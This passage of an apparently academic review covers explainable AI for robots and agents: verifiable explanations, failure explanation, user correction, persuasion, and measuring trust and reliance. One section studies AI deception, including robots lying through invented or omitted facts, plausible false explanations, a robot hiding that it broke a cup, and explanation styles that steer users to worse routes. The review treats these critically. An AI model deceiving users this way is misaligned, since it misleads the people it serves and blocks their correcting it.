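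These results are mainly about people's willingness to check, because every wrong path visibly broke the rules of the maze. Real explanations rarely make errors so obvious, but the role of effort probably carries over to the delivery robot. Forty-five seconds isn't worth a walk across the building to try a door, so the woman will get more use from a premise she can test from memory.

### The argument that explanations help only through verification

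Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when an AI advises a person on a decision, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow an AI that outperforms them can't meet this standard, because the pair would at best equal the AI.

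They collected 29 results from published experiments and judged that the explanation didn't enable verification in 24 of them. Twenty-one of those 24 showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people also achieved it with just the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. In the remaining five results, the explanation did enable verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

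Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that the AI wrongly classifies as positive, highlighting the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reader has to go through the whole review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. By contrast, if someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare such cases to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

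In another of Fok and Weld's examples, which closely resembles the choice of route, an AI has to pick the nearest of a maze's three exits. If it draws a path to the exit it chose, people can see that the exit is reachable but not whether it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict, but haven't tested, that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest paths to all three exits. Likewise, if the robot traces route B on the woman's screen, she can see that B leads to her desk but not that the robot's estimate for A is wrong. An explanation of a choice has to include something about the rejected option. Even with all three paths drawn, a person can compare their lengths but can't easily tell whether the AI has missed a shorter one.

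The clean split is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were public. All five successes also came from mazes or question answering, so the type of task may explain part of the difference.

People can also catch an error without verifying the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, since an AI often makes a mistake for a plausible reason. They add that an AI may be right for a bad reason, so the doctor might reject a correct diagnosis. They also point out that a doctor who rejects the diagnosis, correct or not, has to start from scratch. Starting over is less of a problem with a robot that can replan after a correction.

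Fok and Weld also argue that when an AI explains a single decision, being faithful matters less than being verifiable. This works for a maze, where a person can check that a path reaches the exit however the AI found it. But a locked door doesn't prove that B is the best route. Suppose the robot avoids A because of an old instruction, and a separate program afterwards gives the locked door as the reason. The woman corrects the map, and the next evening the robot takes B again. She can't fix the cause unless the explanation identifies it. Fok and Weld limit their argument to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging.

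### Explaining a failure to someone who isn't an engineer

When a robot stops halfway through a task, the user knows something is wrong but needs to find out what caused it and what she can do about it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) examines which information helps non-experts do this.

Participants watched a simulated robot fail to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The failures had six possible causes, some visible in the scene and others inside the robot. Participants tried to identify the cause and remedy for six failures without any explanation, then for twelve more. For those twelve, one group still got no explanation. The other groups learned which action had failed, and some also heard the reason, the last action the robot had completed, or both. If the object was hidden, for example, the shortest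 explanation was that the robot couldn't find it. The longest was that the robot had finished scanning and couldn't find the object because something was blocking its view.

The researchers excluded ten people who had got everything right without help and analysed the remaining 70. Explanations that included the reason improved people's identification of causes more than no explanation (p = 0.0012) or explanations that described only actions (p = 0.014). They also helped people find remedies, compared with no explanation (p = 0.007). The longest explanations worked best overall and were especially valuable when the fault was inside the robot and not visible. This fits the finding by LeMasurier and colleagues that a robot which said only that it could not detect a screw led many people to the wrong cause.

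Das and colleagues then trained a program on failures in the kitchen to write the longest type of explanation, and tested it in a simulated office. In a second study with 41 people, its explanations helped people identify causes compared with no explanation (p = 0.0005), but the evidence that they helped people identify remedies was weaker (p = 0.06). Across ten training runs, the program produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time on average. Its mistakes included confusing an object too far away with one too close to other objects. A user who trusted that explanation would clear space around an object that the robot still couldn't reach.

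In these studies the robot had detected that an action failed, and Das and colleagues expected ordinary people to understand the failures. The delivery robot on route B has not detected its error, so the woman has to recognise that its reason for avoiding A is false.

### Finding where the user and the agent disagree

An agent that has reasoned through many steps can't state them all, and it may leave out a mistaken one. *Finding Uncommon Ground* proposes that the agent should mention the fact or rule that the user is least likely to share. "Uncommon ground" is the part of the agent's knowledge and reasoning that the user doesn't know or doesn't accept.

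In the paper's example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the cold patio because the cake has to stay cool and is too big for the fridge. The owner is surprised, perhaps because she doesn't know that the cake is too big or that the weather has turned cold. Or she may know both and think that a cake doesn't belong on a patio. She already knows that the cake needs to stay cool, so the robot would tell her nothing new by saying so.

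The robot therefore records how much support each fact and rule has from its dealings with her. A fact has the most support if she told the robot about it, less if the robot knows she has seen it, and still less if she has merely gone along with it in the past. When she asks for an explanation, the robot mentions the item with the least support, in this case the temperature outside. She can then accept the fact or correct the robot for the future. The robot wouldn't let her edit certain fixed rules, such as those that prevent unsafe behaviour.

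This is a promising way to find errors as well as gaps in the user's knowledge, because she has had no chance to dispute a fact with little support. However, it can miss facts that are out of date. Suppose the woman herself told the delivery robot last month that the door on A was locked after six, and this is no longer true. That fact has the strongest possible support, so the robot assumes she knows it and tells her about the wet floor instead. The outdated fact is the last one it would mention. The paper acknowledges that people can change their minds about facts they once supported, but it includes no experiment measuring how often the method picks the wrong fact.

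A conversation can show where the user and the agent disagree without such a record. In *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025) designed such a conversation for programs that help people keep up habits such as exercise. Suppose the program recommends a run and the user objects that it is raining. The program may not have detected the rain, or it may lack the information that she prefers to avoid running in the rain or that she never runs in it. Each possibility calls for a different correction. Wolff and colleagues want users to be able to scrutinise the agent, and say they are not trying to convince users or gain their trust.

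Their agent treats some statements as certain and assumes others unless something contradicts them. If several outcomes are possible, it chooses by a ranking of preferences. The agent first gives a short explanation with the goal, the recommended action and the relevant circumstances, and the user picks the part she disputes. If that part follows from statements the agent treats as certain, the agent shows her a minimal set of those statements. Otherwise it asks what she would have chosen and looks for the reason it didn't reach the same conclusion. For the delivery robot, this dialogue could have the following results.

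| What the agent finds | Example with the delivery robot | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed point follows from statements it treats as certain | Its map lists the door on A as locked after six | Remove the wrong entry |
| It considered her alternative but ranked it lower | It could use A but prefers to avoid slow doors | Change the ranking |
| It has no rule that leads to her alternative | It has never considered crossing the courtyard | Say when the courtyard is an option and how it ranks |
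| Something it inferred earlier rules out her alternative | It has concluded from the cleaning rota that A is closed | Go through the reasons for that conclusion |
| A condition for her alternative doesn't hold | It uses A only if someone is there to open the door | Say that someone is there, or ask why the robot thinks otherwise |

The last three rows matter because the user's objection may be several steps away from the mistake. She disputes the route, but she may need to change an entry in a cleaning rota. The dialogue is more recent than the experiments described here, and Wolff and colleagues had not yet tried it with users. They also still had to work out how to distinguish a permanent change from a one-day exception.

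### Correcting the agent

Todd Kulesza and his colleagues studied what people need to understand before they can correct a program that learns. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), they gave 17 people song recommendations and explanations on paper of how the program had chosen them. They called an explanation *sound* if everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* if it covers the whole system.

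People whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the four best scores for understanding the program. Those with sound but incomplete explanations scored among the worst. A third group received complete but oversimplified explanations, which presented each choice as depending on one feature of the song, although the program combined 100 decision trees. One participant in this group couldn't understand why the program "keeps going back to" loudness and ignored everything else. The program did use other features, but the simplified explanation made it look as if the program had made an error. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in this group.

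With about four people in each group, these comparisons are only suggestive. However, all 17 participants assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a complete list of the features it could use. A user with such a belief may try to correct something that plays no part in the decision.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, introduced the idea that a program explains its prediction to the user, who then explains any correction to the program. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) combined explanation and correction in a single display. Its prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball. It shows which words it uses and how strongly each counts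 towards either sport. The user can add or remove words, drag a bar to change a word's importance, see at once how the predictions change, and undo any step.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible. The program had learned from ten messages and had another 1,185 to sort. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in the right folder.

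| | With explanations and word controls | Filing messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages filed by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Final accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final accuracy if the program uses every word in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with explanations did better after filing far fewer messages, and each of their actions improved the program about twice as much. Their advantage in understanding came mainly from subtle words, which have no obvious link to a topic but still influence the program. But when the researchers let the program learn from every word (last row), the other group's many filed messages more than made up for the missing explanations. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing the reasons from that of being able to edit them, since one group could do both and the other could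 do neither.

EluciDebug follows the principle that a program should always honour the user's feedback, and every dialogue Wolff and colleagues designed ends with a change to the agent. This is reasonable for email folders and exercise plans, where the user is usually the best judge of what she wants. But she may misremember whether a door is locked, and if the robot accepts her correction, it replaces a true entry with a false one and the next delivery takes longer. Model reconciliation has the opposite problem, because it only corrects the user. For facts about the building, the robot could treat her objection as strong evidence and try the door the next time it passes.

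### Errors the user can't find

A user needs some knowledge of the subject to check an explanation. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how groups solve problems, which found that one member can demonstrate a solution only if the others know enough to recognise that it is correct. If a decision aid justifies a treatment by a potassium level, a doctor may notice that the level is normal, but most patients will not. Displaying the information isn't always enough. EluciDebug used a bar chart to show that it considered the number of messages in each folder as well as the words in them, but most participants couldn't answer a single question about the effect of folder size.

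The user can't check other premises directly. The woman can't see the door from her desk, and if she hasn't been that way today, she can't tell whether "the door on A is locked" is true. The robot can help by saying where its information came from and how old it is. If it says it used the lock schedule from March, she may remember that the building changed its hours in May. Giving the source and age doesn't help with predictions. Fok and Weld's example is a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. People can check the defendant's age and record, but the outcome depends partly on things that can't be known in advance.

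An agent that is pursuing the wrong goal can defend a mistake using only true premises. For example, a robot keeps going round the outside of a building because it took the caretaker's instruction for one afternoon as a standing order. When a user asks about its route, it answers that the outside path is clear and dry. She looks out of the window, sees that this is true, and has no reason to object. If the robot says instead that it is following the caretaker's instruction from last Tuesday to stay outside, she can ask the caretaker whether the instruction still applies.

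## Persuading the user that the agent is right

Suppose the robot's map is right this time, and route B is the quickest way to the desk. If the woman doesn't believe this and orders the robot to use A, she waits longer for her parcel. The loss could be far greater if a rescue team ignored a drone that had found a survivor. Persuading someone of a correct decision is therefore a legitimate aim, but an explanation that persuades mistaken users may also persuade users who are right to disagree.

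### Explanations meant to convince

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues define a *justification* as an explanation given when an agent's decision differs from what a person expected, and meant to convince or influence that person. Their agents are drones that help someone search for hidden targets. The drones map how likely each square is to hide a target, update the map from their sensors, and recommend a path. New readings may suddenly change the recommended path, which looks odd to a person who hasn't seen the readings.

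The program decides when to justify a change by comparing its new path with the one the person expects. It can't observe her expectation, so it assumes she expects the last path it recommended. It then calculates two quantities.

- *D* is the difference between the reward the system expects from the new path and the reward the person expects from her own.
- *T* measures how far the paths differ. For every square that lies on only one of them, the program adds *g*ᵈ, where *d* is the square's distance from the person and *g* is a number below 1. Nearby differences therefore count for more. If *g* is 0.8, three squares at distances 1, 2 and 3 add 1.95, while three at distances 6, 7 and 8 add only 0.64.

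The value of a justification is the largest of a weighted *D*, a weighted *T* and a weighted sum of *D* and *T*. The program gives the justification only if its value exceeds the penalty for interrupting. A designer has to set the weights and the penalty for each task.

Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recorded games and rated how useful a justification would be at various points. On a scale from 1 to 5, the moments chosen by this formula averaged 4.16. Justifying every fourth turn produced the same number of justifications but averaged 2.74, and justifying every turn averaged 2.34.

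The formula detects surprises that arise because the system has changed its decision, but not those that arise because the person has information the drones lack, for example from having just walked past a blocked passage. It also measures only the size of the disagreement, not who is right.

Luebbers and colleagues then compared justifications with different content. A *policy-based* justification compares the results of each path, such as the average number of targets the person would find on the new path and on the old one. An *environment-based* justification shows the evidence behind the recommendation by alternating between the old and new probabilities on the map. Each kind had a global version, about the whole search, and a local one, about the next target.

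The 91 participants, recruited online, played a treasure hunt in a maze of 18 by 27 squares. They had 60 turns per round to find up to 25 treasures and could ignore the drones' advice. Each person got one of the four justifications or none. The table combines the global and local versions.

| | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
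| The same, on turns when the formula called for a justification | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move on those turns | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People given policy-based justifications followed the advice more than either of the other groups did and found more treasure. The advice was good, so following it helped, and compliance was strongly correlated with treasures found across all players (r = 0.77). Yet the policy-based group trusted the drones less than people who saw the probabilities did (p = 0.019).

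Luebbers and colleagues think the policy-based justification persuaded people because it gave them little to question. A player can't test a claim that the new path will yield two more treasures. They may be right, but the evidence that the justification itself changed people's minds is weaker than it appears from the overall figures. On the turns when the justification appeared, the policy-based group followed the advice significantly more than the environment-based group, but not significantly more than people who saw no justification.

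They recommend policy-based justifications when the robot is more competent than the person or time is short, and environment-based ones when the person has expertise the robot lacks. They also warn that a policy-based justification for bad advice would cause overreliance, which the experiment couldn't measure because the drones were always competent. In their design for an augmented-reality headset, the drone's confidence in its own guidance determines which kind of justification the user sees. That seems risky, because a drone with an outdated map can be very confident. It would then give the user a policy-based justification, which is harder to check, when she most needs to check the guidance.

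### Whether the explanation has to be true

The drones' comparisons were honest estimates, but Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot surprises an ordinary user, it may be better to give her an explanation she is likely to understand or accept than the true one. They require the explanation to be plausible wherever she is likely to see the robot act. They insist on giving the true reason in accident investigations and for legal compliance, where they note that people are motivated enough to work through it.

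This view has some merit. People often can't give the true reasons for their decisions, because much of their reasoning isn't conscious, yet they still work together. Sakai and Nagai imagine a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula and then explains the answer with a figure. Few people would object, even though the robot didn't use the figure to find the answer.

But a surprised user may be looking at a fault, and then she needs the true reason as much as an investigator does. Plausibility is also a poor guide, because she judges it by her mental model, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot avoids the short corridor because it ends in steps, and she believes the robot can climb them. She would find "The corridor is crowded" more plausible than "I can't climb the steps", but it would leave her mistake uncorrected, and she would be surprised again when the robot avoided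 the corridor on a quiet day.

Sakai and Nagai also describe a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one, and explains that the old cup was dirty. Like the figure, this explanation doesn't describe what led to the robot's action. *Truthful AI* (2021), which argues for standards of truthfulness for AI systems, points out that a simplified explanation can be strictly false and still help people who know that it is. A student who learns that the robot used a formula can still follow the figure and see that the answer is right, but the story about the dirty cup works only while the cup's owner doesn't know that the robot broke it.

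A robot that needs to simplify can therefore say that it is simplifying. Hiding the simplification does harm beyond the single case. Sakai and Nagai doubt that complete accuracy always builds trust, but they expect that a robot that told only lies would destroy trust in explanation itself and make explaining pointless.

### How model reconciliation can produce lies

Model reconciliation normally allows only corrections that agree with the agent's own model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine what happens without that rule.

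In their example, a man called Dave asks a robot in a damaged building for a photograph of the swimming pool. The robot plans to go through the pump room, and Dave, who has the original blueprint, asks why it isn't taking the direct route. The true explanation takes at least two corrections, because rubble blocks the robot's path in two places, but a lie needs only one. The robot could say that there is no door between it and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either statement would make the pump room look like the best route, so by the method's measure each lie is a better explanation than the truth.

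They call the denial a *lie of omission*, because the robot removes something from the model, and the invented rubble a *lie of commission*. The first name is confusing, since the robot does say something false. Sreedharan and colleagues use "lies by omission" in a more familiar sense. A minimal explanation could be accused of them if it leaves the user's other false beliefs uncorrected because they happen to support the plan. In the route example, a robot that mentions only the locked door on A benefits from the woman not knowing that the floor on B is wet.

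Lies of commission take more computation to find than true explanations. A true explanation can use only the differences between the two models, so three differences give 2³ = 8 sets of corrections to try. A lie can use any statement in either model. If each model contains ten statements, there may be 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, even if the robot invents nothing new.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati then remove the agent's model from the problem, leaving a search for changes to the user's model that make any given decision appear best. The delivery robot could take C, which it estimates is slower than B, and tell the woman that A and B are both closed. She would find no fault with the route, so the explanation would be "complete" in this sense even though the robot itself rates the decision as poor.

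According to the paper, a designer has to program such deception deliberately, except for the omissions in minimal explanations. This is true of the algorithms it describes, but may not be true of agents that learn from people's reactions which explanations to give.

### What people said they would accept

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, put a similar case to 147 people. Each imagined an earthquake rescue in which one teammate asks about the other's roundabout path. The true explanation involves several piles of rubble, and falsely saying that one door is blocked would be shorter. Forty-nine people judged a lie they would tell a human teammate, 50 judged a robot's lie to its human teammate, and 48 judged a lie they would tell a robot.

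Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, most clearly when the robot was the one deceived, where about 60% were positive. When the next question added that the teammate would probably find out, support disappeared in both groups where a human was deceived and remained only where a robot was. Across all the scenarios, including others about manipulating a teammate, answers clustered at agreement and disagreement with few in between, so there was no consensus.

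People seem to mind a post-hoc explanation much less when it is accurate. Participants were much more comfortable with the summary that two parts of the building don't connect on the upper map, which was true although the explainer had not used it in planning. With a human teammate, only 15% objected and more than half approved. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the summary to a human.

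These answers are weak support for robots that lie to their users. Nobody in the study was deceived, and approval of lying to a robot is little evidence of how people feel when a robot lies to them. A user who sees the same robot every day is also likely to discover the lie eventually, and approval vanished under that condition. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the question with medicine, where deceiving patients for their own good was once respectable but has lost support among doctors and patients. They add that a patient accepts depending on a doctor because she expects to regain her independence, and that people's relations with machines generally lack this expectation. In their formal paper, they conclude that designers should either avoid such behaviour or get the user's consent in advance.

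### Explanations that persuade without merit

Simply giving an explanation can persuade people, so an agent may not need to lie. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. When she said it was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

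In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a mock-up diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, for example that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

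Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with detailed ones.

The study had only ten people per group, all with a background in IT, so this result is only suggestive. The empty explanation also promised the best result, and the four people who took the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have influenced them more than the word "because". Still, the study supports Eiband and colleagues' recommendation that experiments compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Without the empty one, researchers can't tell whether the content of the real explanation had any effect.

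In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues report a larger experiment on what explanations do when the user's expectation is more reliable than the agent's decision. The 218 participants assessed six job applicants using the applicants' CVs and a program's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% lower than the applicant deserved. Half of the participants also got explanations of the scores.

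Inaccurate scores violated people's expectations more than accurate ones did, and this accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and part of its effect on how closely people followed the scores. The researchers had predicted that explanations would make people more aware of the mismatch by sending them back to the relevant part of the CV. Instead, explanations made little difference when the score was accurate, and when the score was wrong, people who saw an explanation stayed closer to the score than people who didn't.

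### Deception with ordinary explanation methods

Tim Miller's findings about how people explain things have guided much of the work on explainable agents. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that knowing what people like in an explanation also means knowing how to deceive them. Their example is a shopkeeper who pays to have a navigation program send drivers past the shop.

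Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed each route's time. An agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and people chose again. Each of the four agents used a different style of explanation.

| Agent | What it did | How often people switched to its route |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Discussed road layout, traffic signals and so on at length, all truthfully, without adding anything useful | Over 43% |
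| Contrastive | Compared its route only with routes that were worse | Over 43% |
| Statistical | Gave general formulas relating time, distance and speed | 15% |
| Sociable | Flattered the user's taste | 18% |

All but six participants changed their minds at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their car, 40% picked the exhaustive one and 38% the contrastive one, while 12% wanted none.

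The map showed the travel times throughout, so participants could see that the recommended route was slower, but they often took it anyway. This suggests that giving people a premise they can check may not be enough to keep them from following a bad recommendation. Unlike the drivers in the shopkeeper example, though, participants lost nothing by taking the slower route, and some may have assumed that the agent had information about traffic that the map didn't show.

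The contrastive agent's trick also depends on choosing the foils itself, since it compared its route with bad alternatives. If a user asks "Why not the blue route?" and the agent has to make that comparison, she sees that the blue route is faster. The finding is therefore more a reason to let users name the foil than to give up contrasts.

Masters and colleagues go further. In their guidelines, they advise designers to present only relevant information, help users make their own comparisons instead of supplying contrastive explanations, minimize human-like qualities, and make the origin of a decision available on demand, with the full data. To test these guidelines, they built a fifth agent that still recommended the wrong route but listed the options in a table ranked by speed. People switched to its route 10.7% of the time.

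This agent differed from the others in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the test which guideline mattered. It also recommended only bad routes, so it may be less persuasive in general, not just when it is wrong. In that case, people would also reject more of its correct but surprising decisions.

### Whether explanation must sometimes fail

In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue formally that explanation can fail even when both parties are rational, honest and motivated, communicate perfectly and share some knowledge. When it fails, the user must either reject the agent's advice or take it on trust.

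In their model, the explainer's knowledge is a network of *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer has to find a shared one that links to it. The explainer doesn't know which concepts are shared and tries them one at a time. In the simplest version every concept links to every other, so any shared concept will do, and the expected number of attempts is

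*N* / (*K* + 1).

With 300 concepts and 10 in common, this comes to about 27 attempts. With only 2 in common, it is 100.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two share less than the explainer had thought. If the explainer initially considers every possible amount of overlap equally likely, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. (The formula printed in the paper gives less than 1/3 for the second attempt, but the paper's updating rule gives exactly 1/3.) If the time spent on an attempt is worth 15% as much as a successful explanation, only the first five attempts are worth making. The two may therefore reasonably give up even though they share a concept they haven't yet found.

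That result holds for this starting belief, but the paper's general rule makes the parties stop too early. Under the rule, they stop as soon as the next attempt costs more than its expected benefit. Suppose they know that exactly one of three remaining concepts is shared, success is worth 1, and each attempt costs 0.4. The next attempt has an expected benefit of 1/3, so they would stop. But if they continued until they succeeded, they would need two attempts on average, at a cost of 0.8, for an expected net gain of 0.2.

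A more serious problem with applying the model to surprised users is that its explainer searches without any idea of what the listener knows. Truong and colleagues regard their fully linked network as the most favourable case for explanation, and in terms of links it is, but real explainers usually have some idea of what the listener knows. The robot can infer from the woman's question that she knows about the short corridor, and she can say which part of its answer she didn't follow. They also share most of the relevant concepts, such as doors, floors and delays. If they share half of 300 concepts, the expected number of attempts is about two.

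The argument is stronger for a system whose reasoning uses few ideas that people have. The paper concludes that more knowledgeable explainers find explaining harder, but this assumes that their extra knowledge adds nothing to what they have in common with the listener. Other assumptions make explaining too easy. For example, the listener accepts any chain of links, however long, whereas real users get tired.

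The model doesn't account for an agent that is wrong. In it, an explanation succeeds once it connects a claim to something the listener knows, even if the claim is false. Truong and colleagues warn in their discussion that language models may win trust with facile explanations and so reduce people's demand for real ones. Their remedy is a record of reliability that people can verify independently, like the one that makes them trust calculators. This weakens the title's claim, because a user who relies on such a record has evidence for her trust even if she can't follow the explanation.

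### What separates honest persuasion from manipulation

An honest agent can argue for its decision as long as the user can still reject that decision for good reasons. Whether the user can do so depends largely on what else the agent discloses.

The agent's explanation should include the evidence against its decision and mention the best alternative. The robot could say, "I took B because the first door on A is locked. If someone can open it for me, A is faster." This is true by the robot's own estimate. In the diet study, five of the people given detailed explanations rejected the salad because its advantage over the other meals seemed too small to justify ignoring the mother's tastes. They could weigh the recommendation because they could compare the salad with the other meals.

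Stating an agent's confidence can persuade users even when that confidence has no basis. The four people in the same group who did choose the salad said they had done so because the system was so certain, but the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, and its certainty was invented. A confidence figure misleads users unless it matches how often the agent is right. The delivery robot may be 95% sure that B is the fastest route on its map, but that figure doesn't include the chance that the map is out of date.

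The agent should also make clear where the explanation came from. Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could call any post-hoc explanation a lie, because it presents a model that played no part in the decision. Calling an accurate summary a lie seems too harsh, but users generally can't tell a summary from the real reasons, so the agent has to say which it is giving. This matters especially for language models, whose stated reasoning may not be what produced their answers.

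None of the experiments described here tested whether an agent that discloses all this can still convince people when it is right. It will probably convince fewer people than an agent that gives a confident, one-sided answer, and if the agent is a robot with a good record, this will cause some avoidable delays.

Sometimes the agent isn't allowed to give the real reason. The building's manager may want the corridor quiet for a confidential meeting, and a false story about a wet floor would satisfy the woman at once. *Truthful AI* suggests that a system in this position refuse to comment. The refusal protects the secret only if the robot also declines to discuss that corridor on days when nothing is going on there.

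## Measuring what the explanation does to trust

To find out whether an honest explanation still convinces people, a designer has to test it on them. The easiest test is to ask users how much they trust the robot with and without explanations. But if the woman at the desk reports more trust, the designer can't tell whether she now accepts more correct detours, more pointless ones, or both. To find that out, the designer has to watch what she decides in cases where someone knows which route was faster.

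### Recording the user's answer before and after

A suitable test repeats four steps over many cases.

1. The user gives her own answer, for instance by looking at a plan of the building and choosing a route for the robot.
2. She sees the agent's decision.
3. She gets the explanation.
4. She gives her final answer, which may be the agent's or her own.

Unless the user gives her own answer before seeing the agent's, her final answer doesn't show whether the agent influenced her. If the agent recommends route B and she chooses it, she may have followed the agent or wanted B from the start. Her reliance on the agent is clearest when her first answer differs from the agent's. Informative explanations are meant for these cases, where the agent's decision isn't what she expected.

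The tester then sorts the disagreements by who was right. If the user keeps her answer when the agent was right, that counts as underreliance, and if she switches when she was right, that counts as overreliance. A single total would hide the difference. (With more than two options, both sides can be wrong, and those cases need a separate count.)

A user may also switch just because she has seen the agent's decision. A second group should therefore go through the same cases without step 3, and a third should get an empty explanation like the ones Eiband and colleagues used in their diet app. Alternatively, the tester can ask for an extra answer between steps 2 and 3. This shows directly which users changed their minds after the explanation, but someone who has just rejected the robot's route may not want to reverse herself.

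Cases where the user and the agent agree are worth recording too. If both believe the door on A is locked and both are wrong, the explanation can't reveal the error and may make the user more certain.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a test with two possible answers produces 100 disagreements, and the agent is right in 70 of them. A persuasive explanation makes users switch in 90% of cases, whether the agent is right or wrong. A checkable explanation makes them switch in 80% of cases when the agent is right and 20% when it is wrong.

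| | Correct answers when the agent is right (70 cases) | Correct answers when the user is right (30 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive explanation | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Checkable explanation | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Always following the agent | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Never following the agent | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Users follow the agent 90 times with the persuasive explanation and 62 times with the checkable one. A tester who counted only how often people followed the agent would choose the persuasive explanation, although it leads to 14 fewer correct answers than the checkable one. Users given the persuasive explanation also get fewer answers right than if they had always followed the agent, because they reject seven correct decisions and catch only three mistakes.

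A more accurate agent changes the result. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the agent is right. The share of correct final answers is then

- persuasive: 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*
- checkable: 0.8*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8

If all errors are equally serious, the persuasive explanation is better than the checkable one when 0.1 + 0.8*p* is greater than 0.8, where *p* is the share of disagreements in which the agent is right. This requires *p* to be above 87.5%, but with an agent that accurate, the user hardly needs to decide. If *p* is 90%, then over 100 disagreements the persuasive explanation gives 82 correct answers and the checkable one 80, while always following the agent gives 90.

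*p* is usually lower than the agent's overall accuracy. Suppose the user working alone is right 80% of the time, the agent is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the agent is right in 18% of all cases, and only the user is right in 8%. The agent is therefore right in 18 out of 26 disagreements, or 69%, which is close to the situation in the table. To be right in 87.5% of disagreements with this user, the agent would need an overall accuracy of about 96.6%.

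The threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If following a wrong decision does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the persuasive explanation is better when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than 7*k*. When wrongly following is three times as harmful, the agent has to be right in more than 95.5% of disagreements. For a rescue drone, wrongly rejecting its advice may be more harmful, since ignoring a real survivor is worse than searching an empty room. If it is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 70%.

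### Reported trust can fall while reliance rises

Lee and See (2004) conclude in *Trust in Automation* that people tend to rely on automation they trust, but that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. A questionnaire can still be useful because a user's attitude may affect whether she keeps using the robot at all, which a designer can't tell from a single delivery. But a finding like Winikoff's, that people trusted a system more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions with it.

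Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured trust through both behaviour and self-report. Participants first judged on their own whether each of 15 tweets was offensive. They then judged the same tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a program's verdict beside each. If a participant switched to the program's verdict when it was wrong, the researchers counted this as a sign of trust. Participants also filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire.

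The programs were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw four highlighted words, either those that had most influenced the program or words picked at random. This made nine groups, with 286 valid participants in all. To check that the first kind of highlighting was faithful, the researchers gave each program only those highlighted words. The verdict stayed the same in at least 97% of cases.

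The results for the most accurate program show why one measure isn't enough. Each switching rate is the number of times people made that kind of switch divided by the number of opportunities they had to make it.

| Explanation from the 97% accurate program | Reported trust | Switched to a correct verdict | Switched to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful highlights | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
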